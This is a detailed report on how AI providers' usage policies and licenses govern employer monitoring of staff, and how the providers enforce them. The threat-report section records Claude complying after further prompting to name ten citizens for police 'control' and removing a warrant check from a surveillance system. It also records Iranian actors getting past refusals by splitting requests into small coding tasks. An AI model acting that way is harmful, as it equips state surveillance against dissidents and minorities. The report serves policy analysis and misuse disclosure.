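On 26 February 2025 Microsoft replaced this code, along with separate codes for its face and speech services, with one *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*. It revised the new code on 1 April. Microsoft kept the consent rule almost word for word, but changed "personal information" to "personal data", the term used in EU law. The code now covers all of Microsoft's AI services, so an employer can't avoid the rule by choosing a Microsoft model over one from OpenAI.

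The April revision also added rules for autonomous systems. If the hotel group built an agent that watched the door-card records and cut people's hours by itself, the group would need controls that let staff monitor the agent and step in. The code separately requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions and actions that may affect someone's employment opportunities. The 2024 code had a similar rule but mentioned only decisions.

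A smaller clause in the code's May 2024 version forbade "unlawful tracking, stalking, or harassment". A later copy left this out, and the 2025 version restored it with the word "surveillance" added. The omission probably made little difference, because the code forbade illegal uses throughout this period.

The copy of the 2025 code archived that July lists no revision after April. A newer version may exist, because Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) logs edits to its standard contract but not to the code. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the part of the contract that makes the code binding, fixes the contract terms for the length of a subscription. But customers must comply with the latest version of the code, so Microsoft could tighten its monitoring rules during a subscription.

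### Facial recognition for the police

Microsoft began limiting police use of its technology before it sold generative AI. In 2020 it joined other technology companies in promising not to sell facial recognition to police departments until there was federal regulation, according to Fortune (2022). In May 2024 it added a clause to the Azure OpenAI code of conduct banning facial recognition "by or for" a police department in the United States. The code also barred police worldwide from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

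The American clause briefly lacked the words "for facial recognition purposes", which a Microsoft spokesperson said an earlier update had inadvertently left out, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*. Without them, the clause would have barred police departments from using the service at all, even to summarize a witness statement. The spokesperson said the correction made the code consistent with Microsoft's existing policy on facial recognition.

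That explanation fits the older text. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* noted that an earlier version already prohibited anyone, including U.S. police, from using the service to identify people by their faces. The new clause added less than the headlines suggested. It matters mainly because, unlike the general ban, which exempts approved customers, it has no exceptions.

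A later copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* refers to a "state or local police department", and the 2025 code keeps that wording. That change loosened the clause for federal forces such as the U.S. Park Police. They may not have gained much, because Microsoft's Azure terms in force in September 2026 still deny its facial recognition services to any police department in the United States.

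The words "by or for" can apply to private companies. If local police asked the hotel group to match a suspect's photograph against footage from its lobby, the group would be using facial recognition for a police department.

### Emotions and sensitive traits on Azure

Microsoft forbids inferring people's emotional states from their "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", such as facial expressions and speech patterns. The rule has no exception for consent, medicine or safety. The hotel group could not use an Azure model to judge from a housekeeper's voice whether she was exhausted, even to prevent an accident.

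The rule may not cover what people write. A message complaining about a double shift is not a facial movement or a speech pattern, although writing could count as behavior. One section of the May 2024 code mentioned only facial expressions when describing the ban. The later copy extended that section to physical and behavioral characteristics in general, matching the wider wording already in the code's main list of restrictions.

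Microsoft had withdrawn its own emotion-recognition tools in June 2022, explaining that scientists did not agree on what emotions are or on how reliably a face reveals them. Fortune reported that academics had criticized such tools for years. Microsoft said its 2025 code was meant to align with new regulation such as the EU's AI Act, but the Act allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons. The scientific disagreement therefore supports a ban without exceptions better than the regulation does.

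The AI Act does explain other parts of the 2025 code. Microsoft added a ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and another on using only someone's personality or profile to predict whether they will commit a crime. It also loosened its ban on sorting people by their biometric data by adding two exceptions, one for labeling lawfully acquired datasets and one for law enforcement. Both new bans and both exceptions closely follow Article 5 of the Act.

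The rule on sensitive traits became stricter during 2024. In May it covered traits such as gender and race only when someone inferred them from images or videos. The later version dropped that limit and added nationality and religion, so it also covered, for example, guessing a housekeeper's religion from her messages. The 2025 code went further and forbade inferring "sensitive information" without explicit consent. It exempted lawful use by police, courts and other public bodies under independent judicial oversight, but not use by private employers.

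### Amazon's test of lawfulness

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to its own models and to those of other developers. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) forbids using these models to violate people's privacy rights, "including unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification". That clause doesn't mention consent, notice or the owner of the system.

Because of the word "unlawful," whether AWS allows monitoring depends on local law. In much of the United States, the hotel group's notice would probably make its monitoring lawful, so AWS would allow it. Its hotels in Spain would have to meet the stricter conditions of European data protection law, so the group might have to treat housekeepers differently in the two countries.

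The August 2025 Service Terms from AWS (2025) require customers to obtain consent only where the law requires it. They make customers responsible for giving legally adequate privacy notices and obtaining "necessary consents", and have customers confirm that they have done so. An employer that skipped a required consent would break its contract as well as the law.

The Responsible AI Policy has no separate rules on emotions or trust scores, but it counts decisions to hire or terminate employees as "consequential decisions," which require a risk assessment, testing and appropriate human oversight. It doesn't specify who must review a decision or whether the employee must be told about the AI. AWS can ask customers, including employers, what they intend to use its AI services for.

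AWS dates the policy 13 January 2025, and a copy from July 2026 has the same date. The policy has no changelog, so it is unclear whether the January revision tightened, loosened or kept the monitoring rule.

### How a provider's rules combine with a developer's

An employer that uses a model through a cloud service often has to follow two sets of rules. If the hotel group uses Claude through AWS, it must comply with both AWS's policy and Anthropic's. Its American hotels may satisfy AWS's policy by giving notice but still break Anthropic's tracking clause, which requires consent. In practice, the group has to follow the stricter rule on each point.

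If a developer makes an exception for a customer, the cloud provider's rule still applies unless the provider also agrees to the exception. This is why the Pentagon needed Anthropic's partner platforms to accept the special terms for Claude.

On Azure, the combination of rules depends on how Microsoft sells the model. It sells some models itself, and its *Model-specific terms for Microsoft Foundry* add conditions from particular developers (Foundry is Microsoft's service for choosing and running models). For Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, Microsoft adds xAI's acceptable use policy and names xAI as a third-party beneficiary. xAI can therefore enforce the policy against the hotel group, even though the group's contract is with Microsoft. The terms do not reproduce the policy, so customers have to look it up separately and watch for changes.

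The developers' additions differ widely. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, forbids uploading pictures of people without their consent, so a hotel that wanted to generate images of its staff in a new uniform would need their permission. The terms of Mistral, a French developer, forbid violating other people's rights but do not mention monitoring. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit espionage in a clause about activities that risk death or injury, so that clause would not stop an employer from reading staff messages.

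The same page has no added terms for OpenAI's models. An employer that uses GPT through Azure therefore appears to follow Microsoft's code instead of OpenAI's usage policy, and OpenAI's revisions do not automatically affect it. This can change which uses are allowed. A bus company that wants to detect dangerous anger in its drivers' voices might be able to show OpenAI that this is necessary for safety, but Microsoft's code has no safety exception.

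Microsoft also offers models that it does not sell itself. Its contract calls them "Non-Microsoft Products", and they come with their developers' terms. Claude seems to be one of them, because it runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and is billed through Azure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. On 1 June 2026 Microsoft changed its Azure terms so that its code of conduct also applies to these models.

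Microsoft wrote that it had clarified which models count as non-Microsoft products and "added that their use is still subject to" the code. It is unclear whether this rule was new, because "still" suggests that it already applied while "added" suggests that it did not. An employer could reasonably have thought that Microsoft's code didn't cover products sold under another company's terms, so the text became stricter for that employer, whatever Microsoft's earlier practice was.

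The June revision also moved the developers' conditions from the Azure terms to a documentation page. This shortened the contract but may make changes to the conditions harder to follow, since the log covers the contract. An employer that wants to know whether xAI or Meta has new conditions now has to check the documentation page.

### Downloaded Llama models

Meta releases the weights of its Llama models under a license that includes an acceptable use policy. The policy for Llama 2, released in July 2023, barred people from collecting, processing or inferring sensitive or private information about individuals without the rights and consents that the law requires. This rule could apply even to a single search of someone's private messages, because using a model to read them is a form of processing.

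Meta reworded the clause for Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and kept the new version for Llama 4 in April 2025. The clause now prohibits the same activities unless the user has obtained the right to carry them out in accordance with the law, and it explicitly mentions information about a person's identity. It no longer mentions consents separately, but this changed little, because an employer that needs consent by law has no right to proceed without it. The mention of identity slightly tightened the wording for an employer that wants to identify an anonymous critic.

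All these versions leave the main question to the law, as AWS does. Llama's policy goes further on employment by forbidding discrimination and other "unlawful or harmful conduct". The word "harmful" could cover a lawful but cruel use of monitoring, such as cutting a housekeeper's hours because door-card records show she is slower since an injury. Meta doesn't define the term, so employers have little guidance on what the policy forbids.

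Customers who use Llama through Microsoft's Azure have different rules. The conditions that Microsoft lists for Llama 3 and 4 omit Meta's privacy clause, but Microsoft's own consent rule applies. The hotel group therefore needs "valid consent" for nightly tracking if it uses Llama through Azure, but only a legal right if it downloads the model. Customers based in the European Union can't use Azure to run Llama models that process images.

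Meta's policy also bans military use and espionage. In November 2024 the company announced an exception allowing U.S. national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, but it did not change the rule for everyone else.

### Models released without rules on use

Some developers release model weights without a usage policy. Mistral released its first model in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software license, and has used the same license for many models since. The license covers copyright, patents and notices but doesn't restrict what people do with the software, so only the law limits an employer that runs one of these models to monitor its staff. Mistral has released some other models under more restrictive licenses, and customers of its hosted services accept separate terms.

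DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of downloadable models, initially had rules but later dropped them. Its October 2023 model license prohibited generating or spreading personally identifiable information without proper authorization. It also prohibited fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, and uses that discriminate against people because of their social behavior or predicted personality.

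In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT license, another standard software license, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. That March it moved an updated version of its V3 model to the same license. On paper, this greatly loosened the rules. The 2023 license would have barred the hotel group from letting a model dismiss housekeepers automatically where this harmed their legal rights, and R1's license has no such term. DeepSeek said the change would let people use and build on its models freely, which is consistent with the license's text.

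A cloud provider can restore rules that a developer has removed. If the hotel group rents a DeepSeek model from Microsoft, Microsoft's code of conduct applies in full, including the ban on inferring emotions. The group can avoid those rules by downloading the weights and running them on its own server. If it runs them on an ordinary rented server, the provider's general terms apply, but its AI rules may not. The AWS policy, for example, covers the AI services and models that AWS provides, which does not clearly include a model that the customer supplies.

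### What a license cannot do

A developer that hosts its own model can look at how customers use it. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days on every platform that offers the model, and for up to two years if its systems flag them, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Microsoft temporarily stores prompts and outputs from the models it sells directly so that it can look for abuse, unless it has exempted the customer.

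When the hotel group runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no third party receives the housekeepers' messages, and Meta has no record that a search took place. Keeping the messages in-house can be good for the housekeepers' privacy and is a common reason for choosing a downloaded model. However, Meta would learn of a violation only if someone told it.

Meta also requires a company that builds Llama into a product to display the words "Built with Llama", which helps Meta find some uses of the model, such as software that a vendor advertises for monitoring hotel staff. The notice helps less when a hotel group builds a tool for itself, because outsiders may never see the page that carries it.

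If a former manager does send Meta proof, Meta can end the license and demand that the group delete the model, but it cannot switch the model off. If the group refuses, Meta has to sue, probably to protect people who are not its customers from losses that Meta does not bear. The housekeepers are not parties to the license, so they would have to rely on employment or privacy law.

The legal basis for such a lawsuit is also uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights, because a computer calculates them rather than a person writing them. If copyright doesn't protect them, the developer has to rely on the license as a contract. That contract is easier to enforce against a company that accepted the terms when it downloaded the model than against one that copied the file from somebody else and never agreed to them.

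Revisions also have less effect on downloaded models. When Microsoft changes its code of conduct, every customer has to follow the new version, but people who already had Llama 2 could keep using it under the 2023 terms after Meta rewrote its privacy clause for Llama 3.2. A developer can tighten the rules for its next model but can't easily do so for one it has already released, so an employer that dislikes a new rule can stay with an older model. The employer gives up some quality by doing this, and gives up more as newer models improve.

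License conditions still have some effect, though it is strongest on companies that would mostly have obeyed the law anyway. A large hotel group has lawyers who read licenses, and its insurers and business partners may ask whether it follows them. A vendor that breaks Meta's terms may have trouble selling to cautious customers.

The table compares the monitoring rules of these six companies.

| Company | Permission test for monitoring | Last revision found | Effect on the rule |
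|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The person's valid consent for ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking; otherwise the law | Code: 1 April 2025. Models covered: 1 June 2026 | Consent test unchanged since 2024; tightened by covering more models |
| Amazon | The law | 13 January 2025 | Unknown |
| Meta, downloaded Llama models | The law | September 2024, with Llama 3.2 | Slightly tightened by naming identity |
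| xAI, Grok on Azure | Microsoft's test, plus xAI's own policy | Not established for xAI's policy | Not established |
| Mistral, models under Apache 2.0 | None in the license | None; a standard license since September 2023 | Unchanged for these models |
| DeepSeek, downloaded models | None in the license since R1; previously authorization for personal information | January 2025, with R1 | Loosened |

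## How the rules are enforced and what misuse has been found

A developer is more likely to notice violations when it hosts the model itself. Suppose an insurance company, without its claims handlers' consent, sends their chat messages to a hosted model every night and asks who seems likely to resign. The developer still has to spot these requests among millions of others and work out that they break a rule.

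### From detection to appeal

A model may enforce the rules by refusing a request. Marks & Clerk noted that Claude could already end persistently abusive conversations before Anthropic banned cruelty toward its models, so the model was doing much of the enforcement. Refusals work similarly for surveillance, but a user can rephrase the request and try again.

Developers also run separate software that checks what users send. Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, written when Claude produced only text, describes classifiers, programs trained to recognize violations in users' prompts. When a classifier detects a violation, the company can act automatically and immediately.

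People then review some of what the software flags. In 2025, Google's guidance for developers using its Gemini models gave the clearest account of the steps. Authorized employees could assess flagged material, and Google could then contact the customer, temporarily limit or suspend access, or close the account as a last resort.

Anthropic similarly says it may warn a customer, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Its policy does not require it to use the milder penalties first, and allows it to act on a suspected violation. The insurer could therefore lose access before anyone had asked whether its claims handlers consented.

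A banned user can appeal, but Anthropic reviews its own decision. Waiting for that review can be expensive for a business, because a ban aimed at the nightly search would also stop the insurer from using Claude to draft letters to policyholders. If the insurer bought its software from a vendor, Anthropic might have to choose between asking the vendor to deal with that one client and cutting off all of the vendor's clients.

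### What a developer can see of a business customer

Investigators can read old requests only if the developer has kept them. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* announced a default retention period of 30 days in 2024. A year later, the company began keeping chats for up to five years if consumers let it train on them, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, the change did not affect business or API accounts. A manager who pastes staff messages into a personal account may therefore leave a record that lasts much longer than that of an employer that analyzes the whole department through the API.

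Some businesses negotiate shorter retention periods. As of 2025, OpenAI normally kept API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but it could exempt approved customers. Anthropic also offered agreements under which it didn't store a customer's requests, though it still kept its safety classifiers' results. Anthropic might therefore know that a request had been flagged but be unable to read it. Claude Fable 5 is an exception because of its 30-day retention rule.

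Identity checks also focus on consumers. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that from July 2026 Anthropic could ask users of its consumer plans for official identification, but that the new terms did not cover business subscriptions. This exemption matters less than the difference in retention, because a business normally gives its name when it signs a contract. But if the insurer uses a vendor's product, Anthropic may know only the vendor's identity.

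The biggest obstacle is that a request doesn't show whether the people being monitored have consented. Even if Anthropic read every word the insurer sent, it would see the same names, messages and question about who might resign whether or not the staff had agreed. Anthropic would have to ask the customer, and it has not said that it routinely does.

Child sexual abuse material is illegal in itself, so software can look for it by comparing files with a database of known images. No similar database could show which employees have consented to monitoring. Matching against known images produced more than four-fifths of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the U.S. clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026.

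### The surveillance cases Anthropic found

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on surveillance has ten case studies.

| Who, in Anthropic's assessment | What they used Claude for | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor, apparently the Israeli-Singaporean firm S2T | Building a platform that sorted social media users by location, demographic group and politics | People in Iran and the Persian Gulf |
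| China: probably a state security contractor (low confidence) | Profiling members of chat groups and trying to recruit informants | Uyghurs in Syria |
| China: a religious affairs intelligence operation | Writing dossiers and daily digests | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures |
| China: people linked to local police and state security | Monitoring online opinion and naming people for police action | Petitioners, activists and dissidents abroad |
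| China: a contractor with government clients (medium confidence) | Scoring posts and news articles by political sensitivity | Dissidents, minorities and foreign media |
| Iran: two units linked to paramilitary and security agencies | Building tools to identify people, and an interface to a shared system of case files | Iranians at home and abroad |
| Mali: one consultant working with state intelligence | Designing a system to intercept calls and messages | Users of about 25 million SIM cards |
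| Iran-linked actor | Automating profiles from public sources | People in Israel and the Jewish diaspora |
| Iran-linked actor, also developing state software | Designing parts of a system that combined license plates with phone identifiers | People in Iran |
| Iranian actor using free accounts | Developing spyware and phishing pages | People in Iran |

Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) emphasized how few people these operations needed. In China, one office using an AI assistant had replaced many teams of analysts and was producing thousands of investigations a month.

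Many of the actors used Claude for programming. The Malian consultant used it to design the surveillance system, which ran on other models on local computers. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a step that required a warrant before the system wrote a file on somebody's phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's access to Claude but did not switch off the system.

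Anthropic rarely explains how it first noticed the surveillance operations. Elsewhere in the report, it credits its own detection systems and investigations and, in one case, a tip from OpenAI about an influence campaign in Kenya. Some users made identification easier, including a member of the religious affairs operation who told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

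Anthropic says it banned the accounts in every surveillance case and used what it learned to improve detection. It shared information with other companies and authorities where an operation extended beyond its service. It caught the apparent S2T project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets.

Claude's safeguards had mixed results before the bans. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a user linked to the Chinese police, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to be put under "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Claude refused the two Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but often helped them build the software for it. It also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian actor, who then had more success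 by splitting the work into small programming tasks.

An employer's request could get through in the same way. A script that exports chat messages and another that counts messages per person look like routine office programming. Only someone who sees both scripts and knows how the employer wants to use the results can tell that they are parts of a tool for tracking staff.

### Whether these cases led to the 2026 rewrite

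Anthropic's October announcement lists surveillance among the "new patterns of misuse" behind the update and links to the September report, but it does not connect any case to a specific clause.

However, the new wording fits the cases well. The ban on building surveillance tools matches the Malian system and the Iranian software, and the wording on previously collected data matches the operations that gave Claude batches of old posts. The rule against suggesting whom to investigate would cover the list of ten citizens. These cases, or others like them, probably shaped the surveillance section.

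Anthropic banned all these accounts under its previous policy, so the new rules can't have been the only basis for acting. When it explained the S2T ban, it said the previous policy already prohibited dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents. That supports its claim that the new rules wrote down existing practice. It also suggests that Anthropic was reading its rules broadly, since its 2024 text had no general ban on dossiers.

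Anthropic had used a threat report this way before, citing an earlier one as part of its reason for adding a computer-security section in 2025. Both times, the company found misuse by hackers or governments and then wrote rules for every customer. The consent requirement for analyzing stored messages now applies to insurers as well as to Chinese police bureaus, although Anthropic has published no evidence of misuse by insurers.

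### Similar cases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's threat reports describe similar customers. In February 2025 the company said it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The tool's makers claimed it sent Chinese security services reports on protests in Western countries. The tool appeared to run at least partly on Llama, so banning the accounts could not disable it.

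In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned more users, this time ones who seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One had asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of Uyghurs' movements. Another wanted promotional material for a tool that scanned social media for political and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used either system.

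A February 2026 report described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against the government's critics, including some abroad. The campaign consisted mainly of intimidation and propaganda, but it depended on tracking its targets.

In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that APT42, a hacking group linked to the Iranian government, had tried to use Gemini to build an agent for searching personal data. The agent was meant to turn plain-language questions into database queries, so that a user could find the owner of a phone number, track someone's travel or list people who had something in common. Google disabled the accounts involved.

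An employer could want much the same software for its door-card records. APT42's version is alarming because of who wanted it and how they probably obtained the data, and a developer looking only at the code might not see either.

### The absence of employers

None of these surveillance cases concerns an employer watching its own staff. The closest is the Iranian case, in which Anthropic found evidence that the two units vetted candidates for official positions on behalf of the government. Such vetting is a form of job screening, but a security agency was doing it, using files on people's beliefs and criminal records.

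Employers appear elsewhere in the companies' threat reports, usually as victims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described North Korean workers who used AI to get remote jobs under false pretenses.

One possible explanation is that employers rarely break the rules on monitoring. Some probably read the policy and asked for consent, and others probably use specialized monitoring software that doesn't depend on these models. But the reports are weak evidence for this because of how the companies choose their cases. Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. An insurer trying to learn which employees might resign is neither notable nor novel, so Anthropic could have found many such cases and left them out.

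Anthropic's investigators may not be looking for employers who monitor staff without valid consent. The Straits Times' *China state TV affiliate flags Anthropic data and privacy risks* reported on a post by a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television. According to the post, two of three threat-intelligence jobs that Anthropic had advertised gave preference to Mandarin or Russian speakers with a background in government or military intelligence. The account was trying to cast doubt on the company, but if it described the advertisements correctly, Anthropic was hiring people to find misuse by foreign states. Judging whether a staff handbook amounts to consent would require different skills.

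Employers are also hard to catch, which may help explain their absence from the known cases. They often use business accounts that retain data only briefly, they have little reason to use false identities, and their requests look like personnel work. A developer might also settle a problem with a large customer privately, by sending a warning that leads the customer to change its software.

None of the three companies has used a threat report to publicize action against an employer. Employers therefore have no published case showing how a developer applies these rules to staff monitoring. They can't tell whether Anthropic would treat a signed handbook as consent, or whether a first violation would bring a warning or a ban.

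### What the enforcement figures count

Anthropic publishes totals for all its enforcement. The January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The July edition lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
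| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | About 3% | About 11% |
| Bans for surveillance | Not published | Not published |

The company doesn't explain the increase. It could reflect more users, better detection or a wave of automatically created accounts. The totals also include bans for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many bans were for usage-policy violations, or for surveillance in particular. The two editions give separate figures for only one kind of misuse, child safety.

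The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of harm. The two Iranian units had 16 accounts between them, and one person in Bangladesh used 29 to produce fake news. An insurer monitoring four thousand employees might have only one account, so banning it would add the same amount to Anthropic's total as banning one spam account.

The higher share of successful appeals might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026 or that it became more willing to correct them. In both periods, the share is not an error rate for all bans, because fewer than 4 percent of bans led to an appeal and people who believe a ban was wrong are presumably more likely to appeal.

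OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's because a network can contain many accounts. Like Anthropic's, it covers many kinds of misuse.

### Academic studies

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. It identified 127 distinct restrictions on use, and their number and type varied widely between developers.

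Those counts are out of date, because every major developer covered here has since revised its rules or added new ones. The study also relied on published documents, which show what developers forbid but not how often customers comply.

Later work suggests that disclosure has not improved much. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed their questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that each developer became more secretive. They found that companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and what effects this has, information needed to find out how common workplace monitoring is.

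Outsiders could try to test enforcement, for example by posing as an employer and asking a model to search invented staff messages for critics of a manager. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warned that developers' terms and account suspensions could deter independent safety research. It proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith. Without such a promise, a researcher who checks whether a developer enforces its monitoring rules risks losing their account.

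## Four employer requests tested against successive versions

Suppose a company that makes hospital beds has 900 employees, all in the United States. It owns their laptops and their email and chat accounts. Everyone has signed a page confirming that they received the handbook, in which the company reserves the right to monitor its systems, but nobody has agreed to anything more specific. The IT department wants to build four tools on a developer's API, and the company has no special agreement with the developer.

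- The leak search: A newspaper has printed a confidential plan to end extra pay on Sundays. The security team gives the model the article and six weeks of stored email and chat, including direct messages, from the 40 people who worked on the plan. It asks for a ranked list of likely leakers.
- The union list: Every Friday the model reads employees' public posts and internal messages, then updates a list of people who seem to be organizing a union.
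- The productivity ratings: The model rates 260 clerks who work from home. It uses a log of when they sign in to the company's online order system, what they click on there and how long they pause. It then recommends whom to dismiss. An experienced personnel manager studies each file and can reject the recommendation, and the dismissal letter mentions the AI.
- The mood report: Staff can fill in a survey each quarter. Its first page explains that AI will summarize the comments by team. The company removes the names, and the model describes each team's mood.

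The signed page counts as notice in these tests, not as consent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on staff computers, treats an employee's acknowledgement of its notice the same way. If a developer accepted the signature as consent, Anthropic's and Google's rules would be much more likely to allow the leak search and the productivity ratings.

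"Forbidden" means a clause's wording covers the request. "Permitted with conditions" means no clause covers it as long as the company keeps to the facts above. "Unclear" means a careful reader could defend either answer. The verdicts are based only on the rules on privacy, monitoring and employment. All three developers also ban illegal uses, so a request that breaks the law also breaks the policy.

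The verdicts on OpenAI's February 2023 policy are the least certain because they rest on short headings such as "Activity that violates people's privacy". OpenAI expanded some headings into lists of examples, and an example about monitoring would change a verdict from "unclear" to "forbidden".

The table lists each verdict with the policy wording, or the gap in the policy, that decides it. The last four rows change one fact in each request and retest the requests against the current policies.

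| Policy | Leak search | Union list | Productivity ratings | Mood report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Forbidden: "communication" | Forbidden: "report on their identity" | Forbidden: "behavior" | Permitted with conditions: no rule on emotions |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Forbidden: "communication" | Forbidden: "communication" | Permitted with conditions: review by a "qualified professional" | Forbidden: "people's emotions" |
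| Anthropic, September 2025 | Forbidden: "communication" | Forbidden: "communication" | Permitted with conditions: professional review | Unclear: date of the new emotion wording |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Forbidden: "previously collected data" | Forbidden: "associations" | Forbidden: "online activities" | Permitted with conditions: "aggregated or anonymized analysis" |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Unclear: "privacy" | Unclear: "privacy" | Unclear: "privacy" | Permitted with conditions: no rule on emotions |
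| OpenAI, January 2024 | Forbidden: "communications surveillance" | Forbidden: "communications surveillance" | Unclear: "unauthorized" | Permitted with conditions: no rule on emotions |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Unclear: "private or sensitive" | Forbidden: "social behavior" | Permitted with conditions: "human review" | Permitted with conditions: "an individual's emotions" |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Unclear: "private or sensitive" | Forbidden: "social behavior" | Permitted with conditions: "human review" | Permitted with conditions: "an individual's emotions" |
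| Google, December 2024 | Unclear: "monitor" | Forbidden: "monitor" | Forbidden: "monitor" | Permitted with conditions: no rule on emotions |
| Changed fact | The model sees who was allowed to open the plan, but no messages | The model reads only public posts | The model sees finished orders, not activity logs | The report names the people behind the comments |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Permitted with conditions | Forbidden | Permitted with conditions | Forbidden |
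| OpenAI, November 2026 | Permitted with conditions | Forbidden | Permitted with conditions | Forbidden |
| Google, December 2024 | Permitted with conditions | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |

### Finding who leaked a document

All four Anthropic policies forbid the leak search. The 2023 text had two rules against it, one on going through people's communication without their consent and one on gathering information to report on someone's identity. The June 2024 text kept only the first rule, and Gizmodo quoted the same wording from the September 2025 text.

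A single search of old messages may not have counted as tracking under those two versions, but the clause also covered targeting, and searching for one culprit among 40 named people is almost certainly targeting. Anthropic's current wording removes the doubt about old messages because it refers to previously collected data.

OpenAI's January 2024 ban on communications surveillance covered the leak search. Since October 2025, whether the search is allowed has depended on whether the messages contain private or sensitive information. The employer can argue that it is looking only for a pay plan, which is business information.

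To find the leaker, the model would have to read six weeks of direct messages from 40 people, and some of those messages will almost certainly mention a medical appointment or a quarrel at home. Even if OpenAI allowed the search, the employer might break US labor law by punishing the leaker, because the law generally lets employees discuss their pay with outsiders.

OpenAI itself has reportedly run searches much like this one. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, citing the news site The Information, says the security team responds to a news story about the company's internal affairs by giving it to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

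Palazzolo's original article, *Source*, described the tool as comparing news stories with access logs. The account comes from one unnamed person, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. This special version of ChatGPT may be an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI uses ChatGPT to identify internal leakers by analyzing employee data* (12 February 2026) described the project as part of an effort to protect trade secrets and models from competitors.

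OpenAI's October 2025 policy was in force at the time. None of the three accounts quotes the company on whether that policy would let a customer do the same, or on whether its own staff had authorized the searches.

A customer would be taking a risk by relying on the case as a sign that OpenAI doesn't consider messages on a company's own accounts private. The policy is addressed to people who use OpenAI's services, and a company can allow itself a practice that it denies its customers. The reported tool also seems to do less than the bed maker wants, because it lists the people who had access and does not rank them by what they wrote. Even a customer that copied the tool exactly would be letting a model read its employees' mail, so the verdict would still be unclear.

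Google's current rule leaves the leak search unclear because one search of stored messages may not count as monitoring.

The verdict changes under all three current policies if the model is given no messages, because it is then not monitoring anyone. Suppose the security team gives it the newspaper article, the five drafts of the pay plan and a list of the accounts that had permission to open each draft. By comparing them, the model might find that the newspaper quoted a figure that appears only in the fourth draft, which eleven people could open.

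This holds only if the company stops there or gets consent before going further. If it then has Claude read the eleven people's messages, it is making the original request again for fewer people. A log of who opened the fourth draft is a harder case than a list of permissions. Opening a file on a shared drive is an online activity, and the company would be using the log to pick out a person, so Anthropic's current text probably requires consent even for this small addition.

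### Listing likely union organizers

The union list does worst of the four. Every version of Anthropic's policy forbids it, and so has every OpenAI version since January 2024.

The 2023 ban on gathering information to report on someone's identity covered both the public posts and the internal messages. Anthropic dropped that rule in June 2024, and from then until November 2026, whether the request was allowed depended on the internal messages.

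The current text covers the list under more than one rule. The company would be monitoring communications and associations without consent. A list of names with the evidence for each is also a dossier, and a company that updates it every Friday would struggle to deny compiling it to surveil people. If managers insisted that they only wanted a friendly talk with the organizers, that would help against the words "harass" and "intimidate" in the rule on dossiers, but not against the tracking clause.

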